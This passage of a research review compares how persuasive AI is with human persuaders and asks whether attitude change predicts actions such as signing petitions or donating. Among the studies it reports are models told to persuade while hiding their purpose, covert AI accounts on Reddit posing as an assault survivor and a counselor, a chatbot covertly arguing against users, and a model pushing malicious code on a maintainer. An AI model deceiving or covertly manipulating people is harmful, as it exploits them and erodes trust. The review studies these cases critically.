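| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 3 weeks' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
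| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

People were paid more per conversation the more persuasive they were relative to AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

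AI beat every human group, and its lead over the debaters had a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points. It was ahead on all ten issues. No individual persuader in the first two studies had a larger estimated effect than AI. Among recipients who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups in those studies.

The researchers found the selected laypeople through a tournament in which 1,154 ordinary participants held 9,475 conversations, and those who changed opinions the most moved on. The top tenth or so then did about as well as the professional canvassers. They also had more practice and better incentives than the random laypeople, so selection doesn't fully explain their performance. Still, measuring changed opinions seems to have been a fairly effective way to identify persuasive people, whereas political practitioners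 in Broockman and colleagues' study could barely identify persuasive messages by reading them.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write each message, which averaged 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether this difference explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to reduce it by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the AI.

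Forty-three of the debaters first had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, where they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the recipient, and check what AI would have written at any point. Afterward, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

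The researchers also limited the AI to the debaters' pace and message length in some conversations. This restricted AI averaged 55 words per message and took 92 seconds to reply. Its estimated advantage over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations had more exchanges than theirs (6.4 versus 4.7), so it still wrote about a quarter more words in total. There is therefore no sign that the AI argued better, word for word, than a good debater.

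Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed and length matter because they let AI make more claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between people and AI. The number of claims also predicted attitude change better than the number of words or the number of accurate claims did.

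Recipients' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was restricted, recipients rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower each on a 100-point scale, but their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only six or seven points. So recipients' ratings changed along with their opinions here. However, that comparison was between long messages packed with information and short ones, and two drafts of a letter would rarely differ so much.

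One weakness of this account is that the restriction changed speed and length together, and nobody randomly assigned the number of claims while keeping both the same. Another is that the 89% comes from only 13 averages, which could differ in other ways. The researchers also can't say whether each extra claim adds something, whether more claims raise the chance that one suits the recipient, or whether people simply take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

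Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, told some chatbots to persuade people and others to persuade them with information. The instruction to use information made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4, which moved 19.2% of people to its side with it and 18.5% without it, compared with a control group. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. These results give a reason to doubt the claim-density account, but they don't refute it, since a model can follow such an instruction badly. They suggest that a developer couldn't improve every assistant just by asking it for more facts.

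### From conversations to letters

If AI's lead in conversation comes from its speed, that lead should shrink for finished texts, which are most of what a writing assistant produces. The human persuaders had to compose every message while a stranger waited. The software didn't let them paste in prepared text or type during the recipient's turn, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed them down. The hospice coordinator, by contrast, can spend an afternoon on her letter, look up the cost of a night's nursing and write as much as she likes. AI would save her that time, but replying in under a second gives it no advantage with a donor who reads the letter days later.

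Length may not help much either. In a typical conversation, unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words to someone who was paid to take part and could reply. A lapsed donor who gets a 1,900-word letter can throw it away. Evidence from single messages is consistent with this, since AI's lead there has ranged from zero to a point or two, compared with 4.6 to 8.2 points in conversation. But those studies used different models, issues and human writers, which could also explain the gap.

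Studies that directly compare conversations with AI to single AI messages disagree about which is more persuasive. Noels and colleagues describe one large experiment in which conversations were substantially more persuasive, and another in which written paragraphs worked just as well as real-time conversation. Argyle and coauthors (2025) assigned people either to read one generic message or to have a six-turn chat, in which the AI argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counseling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The chats changed policy attitudes no more than the message did. These findings might be consistent if the amount of relevant information a recipient takes in matters more than the format, since a good paragraph can hold as much as a short chat. This explanation is a guess, and it depends on the claim-density account being right.

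Chen, Kalla and Le tested chatbots against a campaign-style video about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. But the video lasted between 30 and 60 seconds, while the median chatbot wrote 614 words across seven turns. It is useful for a campaign to know that a longer, interactive format beat a short advertisement, but the experiment didn't test who writes better text. Campaigns also have to get voters to start talking to a chatbot, and Noels and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of doing so currently limits how far campaigns can use them. Linch (2026) argues more broadly, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, that AI's visible influence outside experiments is smaller than its experimental results would suggest.

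### Ratings and results on ChangeMyView

Researchers have collected both ratings and results for AI-written arguments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people award a delta to replies that change their view. In Linch's comparison of two of the figures, OpenAI's contractors rated arguments by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while AI accounts that a University of Zurich team ran on the live forum reached about the 98th. Linch takes the gap as some evidence that ordinary tests don't draw out models' full persuasive ability. The gap would also mean that ratings understate what AI text can do.

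In the test described in OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety report on one of the company's models, evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. A model's percentile is the chance that a randomly chosen reply from it scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The system card puts GPT-4o and two newer models between 80% and 90%, slightly above the figure Linch takes from an earlier OpenAI report. When people compared short political messages from OpenAI's models, they chose the newer o1's message over GPT-4o's only 53.3% of the time. Raters seem to distinguish AI text from human text much more easily than one model's text from another's.

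*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the Zurich team's experiment, in which they used AI accounts to reply to posts on the forum for four months. They analyzed 478 posts, excluding those that users had deleted. AI replies written without information about the poster earned a delta 16.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for ordinary human replies. That placed the AI accounts above 98.7% of regular users and 96.5% of the experts who had earned many deltas before.

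OpenAI's 78th percentile and the Zurich team's 98th can't be compared directly, because OpenAI compared individual replies, whereas the Zurich team compared the AI accounts' average success with that of each human user. If we apply OpenAI's definition to the Zurich results by pairing AI and human replies at random, about 81% of pairs are ties, nearly always because neither reply earned a delta. Counting each tie as half a win puts AI at the 57th percentile, and leaving the ties out puts it at the 88th. Because the Zurich figure depends so much on the method, the gap between 78 and 98 doesn't show whether raters undervalue AI text.

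The tests also used different human baselines. OpenAI chose replies already known to be persuasive, while the Zurich baseline covered ordinary direct replies. The Zurich AI replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, not from GPT-4o alone, and an AI judge picked the best of 16 drafts in a knockout tournament. Posters also thought they were responding to a person. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor, among others. Posters may therefore have awarded some deltas more for an invented life story than for an argument. AI replies still beat human ones in both tests.

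The experiment was also a serious breach of research ethics. The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part, and for some replies another model had inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past comments. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's top lawyer called the study "improper and highly unethical" and that the university said it would not publish the results. The evidence is therefore mainly a short summary, so others can't easily check how much the deleted posts or the false identities affected the results.

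Dönmez and Falenska come closer to comparing ratings with results for the same text, and they did so without deceiving anyone. They took 100 posts from before 2016, each with a human comment that had earned a delta, and had GPT-3.5 write a competing reply. Three paid annotators per post then chose the reply they thought more likely to change the poster's mind. The majority picked the AI reply in 83% of cases, even though the human comment had succeeded. The annotators weren't necessarily wrong, because no poster saw the AI replies. Some of the human comments may also have been weak examples, since the researchers counted every earlier comment by the winner in the same thread as successful.

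The style of the AI replies is more concerning. Almost all of them expressed trust, often by opening with phrases such as "I understand your perspective", while successful human comments rarely did. Successful human comments were more likely than unsuccessful ones to convey knowledge or to point out something in common with the poster, and the AI replies did both less often. The annotators still preferred the AI replies. Reassuring openings could plausibly please raters without persuading recipients, though nobody has tested whether they help or hurt with the posters themselves.

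Training on replies that changed minds may not avoid the problem. The Zurich team fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on past comments that had earned deltas. Its replies earned deltas 9.0% of the time, well above the human average but only about half the rate for models without that training. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the better replies came from a mixture of models, so the extra training may not explain the difference. But this kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate successful comments, including whatever in them had nothing to do with their success, and doesn't compare them with comments that failed.

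## From changed opinions to actions

A delta on ChangeMyView records a changed opinion, and most of the results showing that AI is more persuasive than humans are also about changed opinions. The hospice coordinator, however, needs donations. If the messages that change opinions most also get the most people to act, a developer could train an assistant on attitude change without measuring actions. Until 2026, hardly anyone had checked whether this was true of persuasion by AI.

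### Petitions and small donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare. Each participant chatted by text for about seven minutes with an AI model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. In most conversations, the researchers told the model to get the participant to sign a petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling.

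To sign the petition, participants who said they were willing had to go to a separate website, type their full name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization behind it, and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed these steps.

| Action | Effect in the first study | Effect in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
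| Giving part of a bonus to the organization | +4.9% of the bonus (8 pence) | Not measured |
| Directing charity money to the organization and not to an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Clicking a button up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The clicking result is no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, is excluded. The effects on signing are large, matching or exceeding many of those from other experiments with face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The second study may have had a larger effect because it tested strategies meant to get people to act. But a prompt used in both studies raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second, so some of the increase probably came from newer models or different petitions.

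The researchers then asked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The first study combined five models with three kinds of prompt, giving 15 versions, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was .05 across the 15 versions and .18 across the eight strategies, and neither differed significantly from zero.

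One prompt was an instruction to supply facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue, which had worked best for changing opinions in earlier research. In the first study, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of randomly generated persuasion prompts, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the mixture. In the second study, it was again among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst for signing, at 16.2 points. The best for signing, at 23.7 points, was letting the model choose freely among all the techniques. Helping the participant make a concrete plan to sign (21.2) and leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6) came next.

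Participants' own reports fit this pattern. Opinions changed more in versions where participants said they had learned more, with correlations of .87 and .85 in the two studies. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −.15 and −.16.

### Persuading doubters and mobilizing supporters

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues explain the difference using political scientists' distinction between persuasion, which changes what people think, and mobilization, which gets them to act on what they already think. In exploratory analyses, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among people who had. The researchers checked whether this pattern arose because supporters' opinions were already too near the top of the scale to rise, and concluded that it did not.

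The message that changes opinions most may not be the one that prompts the most action. In an invented example, a campaign writes to 1,000 people, half of whom already support its petition. A letter full of facts raises support among the 500 doubters by ten points on a 100-point scale and gets ten supporters to sign. A second letter contains no new facts, but it gives the web address and suggests signing before dinner. It changes nobody's opinion and gets 60 supporters to sign. An experiment that measured opinions would rank the first letter higher, with an average gain of five points against none, although the second collects six times as many signatures.

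AI can also change what people do without changing much of what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to receive information about inflation, a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant, both, or neither. People mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back. This advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their understanding of economics largely unchanged. The researchers suggest that households may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it.

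Lapsed donors have given to the hospice before, so most of them presumably approve of it already. The coordinator mainly needs to get them to give again, so a panel that measures how much each draft raises support for the hospice would measure the wrong thing. Draft A's reply slip probably doesn't improve anyone's opinion of hospices, but it shows a willing donor what to do next.

### How firm the missing correlation is

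A correlation near zero across so few conditions does not show that the true correlation is zero. With 15 conditions, a correlation has to exceed about .51 to be statistically significant, and with eight it has to exceed about .71. Pooling the two studies gives roughly .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.37 to .51. That range makes a strong relationship unlikely, but it includes the .25 that O'Keefe's review implies for ratings and persuasive effects. Attitude change could therefore be about as good a guide to action as ratings are to attitude change, or no guide at all.

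The strategies also differed much less in their effects on signing than on opinion. In the second study, the strongest strategy had about one and a half times the weakest one's effect on signing, but about twelve times the weakest one's effect on support for the petition. Sampling error could therefore hide a real correlation, as it can when comparing two similar drafts.

Sampling error was not the main problem in the second study. The eight effects on signing varied about three times as much as they would from sampling error alone, which implies that around two-thirds of the variation was real. Correcting for the rest raises the correlation only from .18 to about .22. Sampling error is a bigger problem in the first study, because each of its 15 versions talked to only about 430 people. Each version's signing rate therefore has a random error of around two percentage points, which is about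 as large as the true differences that the second study suggests.

The comparison between prompts is better evidence than the correlations. In the second study, the information strategy fell about four points below the average of the other seven, a gap that chance would rarely produce. However, the researchers had picked most of those seven because they seemed likely to get people to act. Information did about as well as the random prompts of the first study. The safer conclusion is that more facts about the issue changed opinions but brought in no more signatures.

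A developer who chose the information strategy because it changed opinions would still have gained about 16 signatures per 100 people, about a third fewer than with the best strategy.

### Canvassers, AI and a £1 bonus

A donation experiment gives more support to persuasiveness ratings. After comparing AI with debaters and canvassers at changing opinions, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a fourth study with real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a control AI that discussed something unrelated, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to provide concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

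| | Effect on the average donation, against control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Professional canvassers | +6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI | +21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| AI's lead over canvassers | 14.7 pence | 11.3 to 18.1 |

AI increased the share of people who gave something by six percentage points, and those who gave in response to it also gave about 13 pence more on average.

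Recipients rated their conversation partner on seven things that might lead someone to donate, including emotional impact, new information and help with making a plan. They rated AI above the canvassers on all seven, and also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings would have led to the correct choice between Claude and the canvassers.

That is only one comparison, though, and an easy one, since the two kinds of persuader raised very different amounts of money. The ratings are also less informative about why people gave. Claude's instructions concerned only the impact of donations, yet its largest lead was in helping recipients form a plan (15.0 points on a 100-point scale), followed by building up their commitment step by step (12.6) and explaining impact (10.3). The researchers suggest that the uniformly higher ratings may partly reflect a general sense of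 having been convinced. If so, a developer could use the ratings to tell that a message had worked, but not which part of it was effective.

Linch objects that the study overstates its result, because the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound and normally seek much larger donations. The objection is fair, as it was for the ten-cent bonuses in Caffier and colleagues' study, but the money was real, and the canvassers knew the charity well.

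The donation study also suggests that what the AI asks for matters. AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus in that study, but by only 4.9% in the petition experiment, where the models were arguing for a signature and the donation was secondary. This explanation is only plausible, because the bonuses, causes and models also differed.

In another experiment, the conversations that participants rated more highly had much less influence on what they then wrote. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative, and came away trusting AI more, than those who heard the case against. When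 participants then wrote mock social media posts, arguing against the conspiracy had a large effect on what they wrote, and arguing for it had little. The posts never went online, so they are weaker evidence about action than a donation.

### What remains after some months

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, and 2,782 people rated their opinions again.

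| | Immediately after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on opinions | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders' effect on opinions | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up (publicly fixed their analysis in advance), but they used the same statistical models as before. They argue that an effect lasting months can't come merely from participants telling researchers what they want to hear.

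Most of the loss probably happens early. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If opinions had continued to lose 60% of the remaining change every month, nothing measurable would have been left after ten months. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough. Changes to some beliefs may also last longer than changes to others. Linch cites an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 cut belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

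The effect on giving did not last either. About four and a half months after the donation study, its participants received another £1 bonus and again decided how much to give to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. AI's estimated lead was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so any remaining lead was far smaller than the original 14.7 pence.

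How much fading persuasion matters depends on when the recipient has to act. It is a bigger problem for election campaigns than for fundraising appeals, because someone who changes their mind about a candidate in spring has to remember it in November, while a donor who fills in the reply slip the day the letter arrives only needs to stay persuaded for ten minutes. But the fading does suggest that one good letter won't make a donor more generous next year, and the hospice would need that kind of benefit to offset the people who leave its mailing list.

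Campaigns could try to compensate by repeating the message, but it is very hard to find out whether the effects would add up. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a single short article or video from partisan media can last up to a week. But they concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of people to detect a cumulative effect from several of them.

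### Persuasion outside the paid session

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes reading what a persuader wrote. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use, giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot. A third group had the unmodified chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

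Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a conversation about politics.

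The effect was probably small because people received little persuasion, not because the persuasion was covert. The models in the petition experiment also hid their purpose, and they collected plenty of signatures. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may hardly mention economic policy in two months, while a conversation set up for persuasion is about nothing else. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how seldom AI gets the chance to persuade than of how well it uses that chance.

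A message's total influence is roughly the number of people who take it in multiplied by its average effect on each person. Ben Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has concentrated too much on the average effect. Exposure to digital content varies far more than persuasiveness does, so a slightly less persuasive message that ten times as many people read will usually have more influence.

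People may also avoid a message because they can see it is meant to persuade them. According to *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), persuasive outreach made people in both the US and the UK feel that it threatened their freedom and consider it less acceptable. In the UK, it also made them less willing to take part. The US estimate was nearly as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so there is little reason to think the two countries differ.

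### The argument over missing effects in the world

Karthik Tadepalli draws a stronger conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI out-persuades experts in studies and denies that this carries over to the real world. If every campaign and intelligence agency has access to such a persuader, he argues, its effects should be visible by now. He looks for them mainly in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and finds four signs that they are missing:

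- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this and lost badly.
- One campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them.
- Effective AI ads should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.
- In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

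The advertising figure measures something different from the persuasion in the experiments. It comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. The group's earlier update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), reported at least 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by early September, and called this an undercount. Its researchers look for ads "generated or enhanced" with AI tools, partly by watching for AI visuals and for deepfakes, which show someone doing or saying something they never did. A human strategist may well have decided what such an ad would argue. If the ad failed, that would show that synthetic video doesn't win elections, but nobody had found that AI persuades that way; in the experiments, it persuaded people through long, fact-filled text conversations.

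The chatbot texts are a closer match. Tadepalli takes the reply rate from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which describes a growing number of campaigns that use AI to hold text conversations with voters. One of these campaigns is that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a strongly Republican West Virginia district who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots record what voters care about and only in some cases try to change their minds. The CBS reporter was more optimistic than Tadepalli and wrote that early research suggests the approach can work.

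A reply rate of 1.7% limits how many voters a chatbot can win over, though it doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on those who reply. If a campaign texts 10,000 voters, 170 answer. If the chatbot wins over one in five of them, about as many as Claude did in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, the campaign gains 34 supporters, or about a third of one percent of the people it texted. That could decide a very close race but would not change the result of almost any other. Tadepalli adds that 10% to 20% of those who answered kept talking for an hour or more, several times as long as the conversations in the studies, so a few voters evidently found the chatbot interesting. He gives no reply rate for texts from human volunteers, so it is hard to say whether 1.7% is a failure.

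The argument from the polls is the weakest of the four. Polls miss for many reasons, and a miss of four points would hide an effect of a third of a point. The polls would also already include any voters whom AI ads had persuaded before the pollsters called. And Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. The election results can count against a very large effect of AI persuasion, but they provide almost no evidence about a small one.

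OpenAI's first report on foreign operations dates from 2024 and describes people using much weaker models. The UK AI Security Institute's more recent *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. It also mentions a test in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. These cases show people and models attempting influence in the world, but the institute's researchers say we can't tell from such examples how effective it is, so the cases only partly answer Tadepalli.

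Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. He finds it surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive AI is. His best guess, which he holds with moderate uncertainty, is that current systems fall between the median person and the median professional across all forms of persuasion. The experiments suggest the upper end of that range, but he gives more weight to his overall impression that AI has had little influence outside them.

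He also takes the University of Zurich team's covert experiment on ChangeMyView seriously as counter-evidence. The AI replies did far better than ordinary human ones, even though nobody was paid to read them. He thinks the deception makes the experiment a more realistic guide to harmful persuasion, because people who use AI for harm will also lie.

The Reddit result can be reconciled with Tadepalli's evidence because people who post on the forum ask for replies, so they already give the attention that a campaign has to win. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is the easy part and getting someone's attention is the hard part. Tadepalli gives a similar explanation, that study participants volunteer their attention.

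AI persuasion may be economic even though getting people's attention is expensive. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with standard campaigning, looking separately at whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon reports their estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If that is right, campaigns have a reason to use chatbots more, and the technology may affect later elections even if it had no visible effect on the results of one.

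Some recipients are harder for users of a writing assistant to reach than others. A manager will almost certainly read a request for a raise from someone she has worked with for six years. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that their persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. Lapsed donors fall somewhere between strangers and colleagues, since they know the hospice but may not open its envelope.

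Unlike donors, raters have to read both fundraising letters, the contractor because comparing them is the job and the coordinator because she has to pick one. Their ratings therefore can't account for donors who give up after the first paragraph. Draft B is twice as long as draft A, so it probably loses more of those donors, and the story of the patient's last birthday can only move the ones who reach it.

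## Applications, complaints and other letters with real stakes

Some recipients have a reason to read what a writer sends them. An employer has a vacancy to fill, a bank has to answer its customers' complaints, and a research funder asks experts to review proposals. Each then makes a decision that matters to the writer, so researchers can study a real outcome without setting up an artificial one.

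An assistant can help these writers with clarity, by making the facts easier to take in, or with persuasion, by giving the recipient more reasons to say yes. Correcting mistakes, putting events in order and stating plainly what a night's nursing costs, as draft A does, all help with clarity. A moving story or a bold promise, such as draft B's promise to transform a family's life, helps with persuasion. Someone who scores a text for persuasiveness may reward either kind of help, but the best evidence of real-world success concerns clarity.

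### Résumés with fewer mistakes

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment from the summer of 2021 on people joining a large online labor market. New members write a profile that serves as their résumé. Half of the 480,948 jobseekers, chosen at random, wrote theirs with a tool that underlined errors in spelling, grammar and usage and suggested corrections. They were 8% more likely to find work than the others (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%), although they did not apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay. The tool mostly improved the weakest résumés.

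The researchers consider two explanations. On the clarity view, a well-written résumé helps employers see what a person can do. On the signaling view, employers take good writing itself as evidence of ability. If so, a tool that corrects everyone's mistakes would lead employers to hire worse workers, and they should be less satisfied with them. But when employers privately rated workers at the end of each contract, those with the tool averaged 8.84 out of ten and those without it 8.835, even though the workers with the tool earned 8.4% more per hour.

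This favors the clarity view, though the study could have missed it if the extra hires were only slightly worse. The researchers calculate that they had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The tool also corrected sentences without adding any claims, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when a jobseeker asks a chatbot to make a résumé more impressive.

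### Complaints that win relief

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, publishes customers' complaints about financial companies and the companies' responses. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analyzed 1,134,512 of these complaints from 2015 to 2024. Nobody had recorded who used AI, so they used a detection program and counted a complaint as AI-written only if it scored 99% or higher. Their share rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024. Companies offered relief, in money or some other form, for 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of those that appeared to be human-written.

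People who use AI may also complain about different things, which would explain part of this gap. Adjusting for the date and about 200 types of issue roughly halves it, to around five percentage points. The researchers then tried to isolate the effect of AI with instrumental variables, which are factors that make people more likely to use AI but should not affect the company's decision in any other way. They used the share of households in the customer's zip code with internet access and the share of residents there who speak a language other than English at home. With these, they estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 points (4.9 to 8.9). They also found that AI appealed more to people who would otherwise have had a poorer chance.

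The estimate depends on the assumption that those two facts affect the decision only through AI use. They did not predict relief in the years before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption. But they predict AI use rather weakly. Ten more percentage points of internet access in a zip code raise the odds that a complaint is AI-written by only about 9%.

Three randomized experiments avoid this problem, but their decisions were hypothetical. Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT edit real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, from 1 to 7. The edited versions scored 0.31 points higher in the first experiment and 0.32 in the second, whose participants had worked in finance. In the third, where the edited and original complaints were equally long, the difference was 0.17. Length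 may therefore explain some of the benefit, although the third experiment also used different complaints.

The preparatory studies include a rare direct comparison between ratings and a real-world outcome. In one study, 216 people read 108 real complaints, half of which had won money from the company, and rated how likely they would be to offer compensation. The successful complaints averaged 4.75 out of 7 and the unsuccessful ones 4.20, so outsiders' ratings can help predict real decisions. However, these raters were asked to make the company's decision, which is a better question than whether a text is persuasive. The complaints also described different grievances, so raters could judge the strength of each case, which would not differ between two drafts of the same complaint.

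Editing raised the average score for professionalism from 4.16 to about 5.9 and for clarity from 4.74 to about 5.8, but it raised the stated likelihood of compensation by only about a third of a point.

### Letters to legislators and donors

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a field experiment that Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran in 2020. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters, had it write new ones, and sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, choosing at random between human and AI letters. Reply rates differed by just 2% overall and were virtually identical on gun control and health policy. AI letters got fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but the gap was only 4%.

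GPT-3's letters therefore got replies nearly as often as students' letters did. But legislators' offices reply to constituents as part of the job, and a polite reply need not mean that anybody changed a vote. The experiment is better evidence about whether AI text passes as a constituent's letter than about whether it persuades.

The closest evidence on fundraising is an experiment in *AI helps until you say it does*, in which Niu, Wang and colleagues gave participants either AI-generated or human-written letters. Both kinds increased donations by similar amounts, even when a person had edited the AI's letter or AI had edited the person's, as long as nobody disclosed that AI was involved. Tailoring a letter to its reader may matter more than who wrote it. In experiments by Caffier and colleagues, appeals did better when they fitted the individual reader and worse when the personalization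 was false.

### What a tailored letter used to show

Tailoring can help a writer even when the tailored details are of no use to the recipient, because tailoring used to take work. Economists, following a model that Michael Spence published in 1973, use the term "signal" for an action that takes effort or money and reveals a hidden quality. The action has to take less effort or money for people who have the quality than for those who lack it. Otherwise everybody would do it, or nobody would, and the recipient would learn nothing from it.

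Suppose the hospice advertises for a fundraiser and 100 people apply, 20 of whom would be good at the job. The manager has time for ten interviews and can't tell from the résumés which applicants are good. The good candidates already know the work, so each can write a letter tailored to the hospice's situation in two hours, while most of the others would need six. Every applicant would spend up to four hours for a 40% chance of an interview. So the 20 good candidates write tailored letters, as do five others who write fast, and the remaining 75 send a standard letter. The manager interviews ten of the 25 who wrote tailored letters, chosen at random, and on average eight of them are good candidates.

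Then one of the 75 gets an AI assistant, which writes her a tailored letter in a minute. Her chance of an interview rises from zero to 10 in 26, or 38%. There are still only ten interviews, so her gain equals the combined loss of the other 25 people with tailored letters. Once everybody has the assistant, the manager receives 100 tailored letters, learns nothing from them, and chooses at random. In this invented example, an independent panel also rates the letters.

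| | Before AI | One applicant uses AI | Everyone uses AI |
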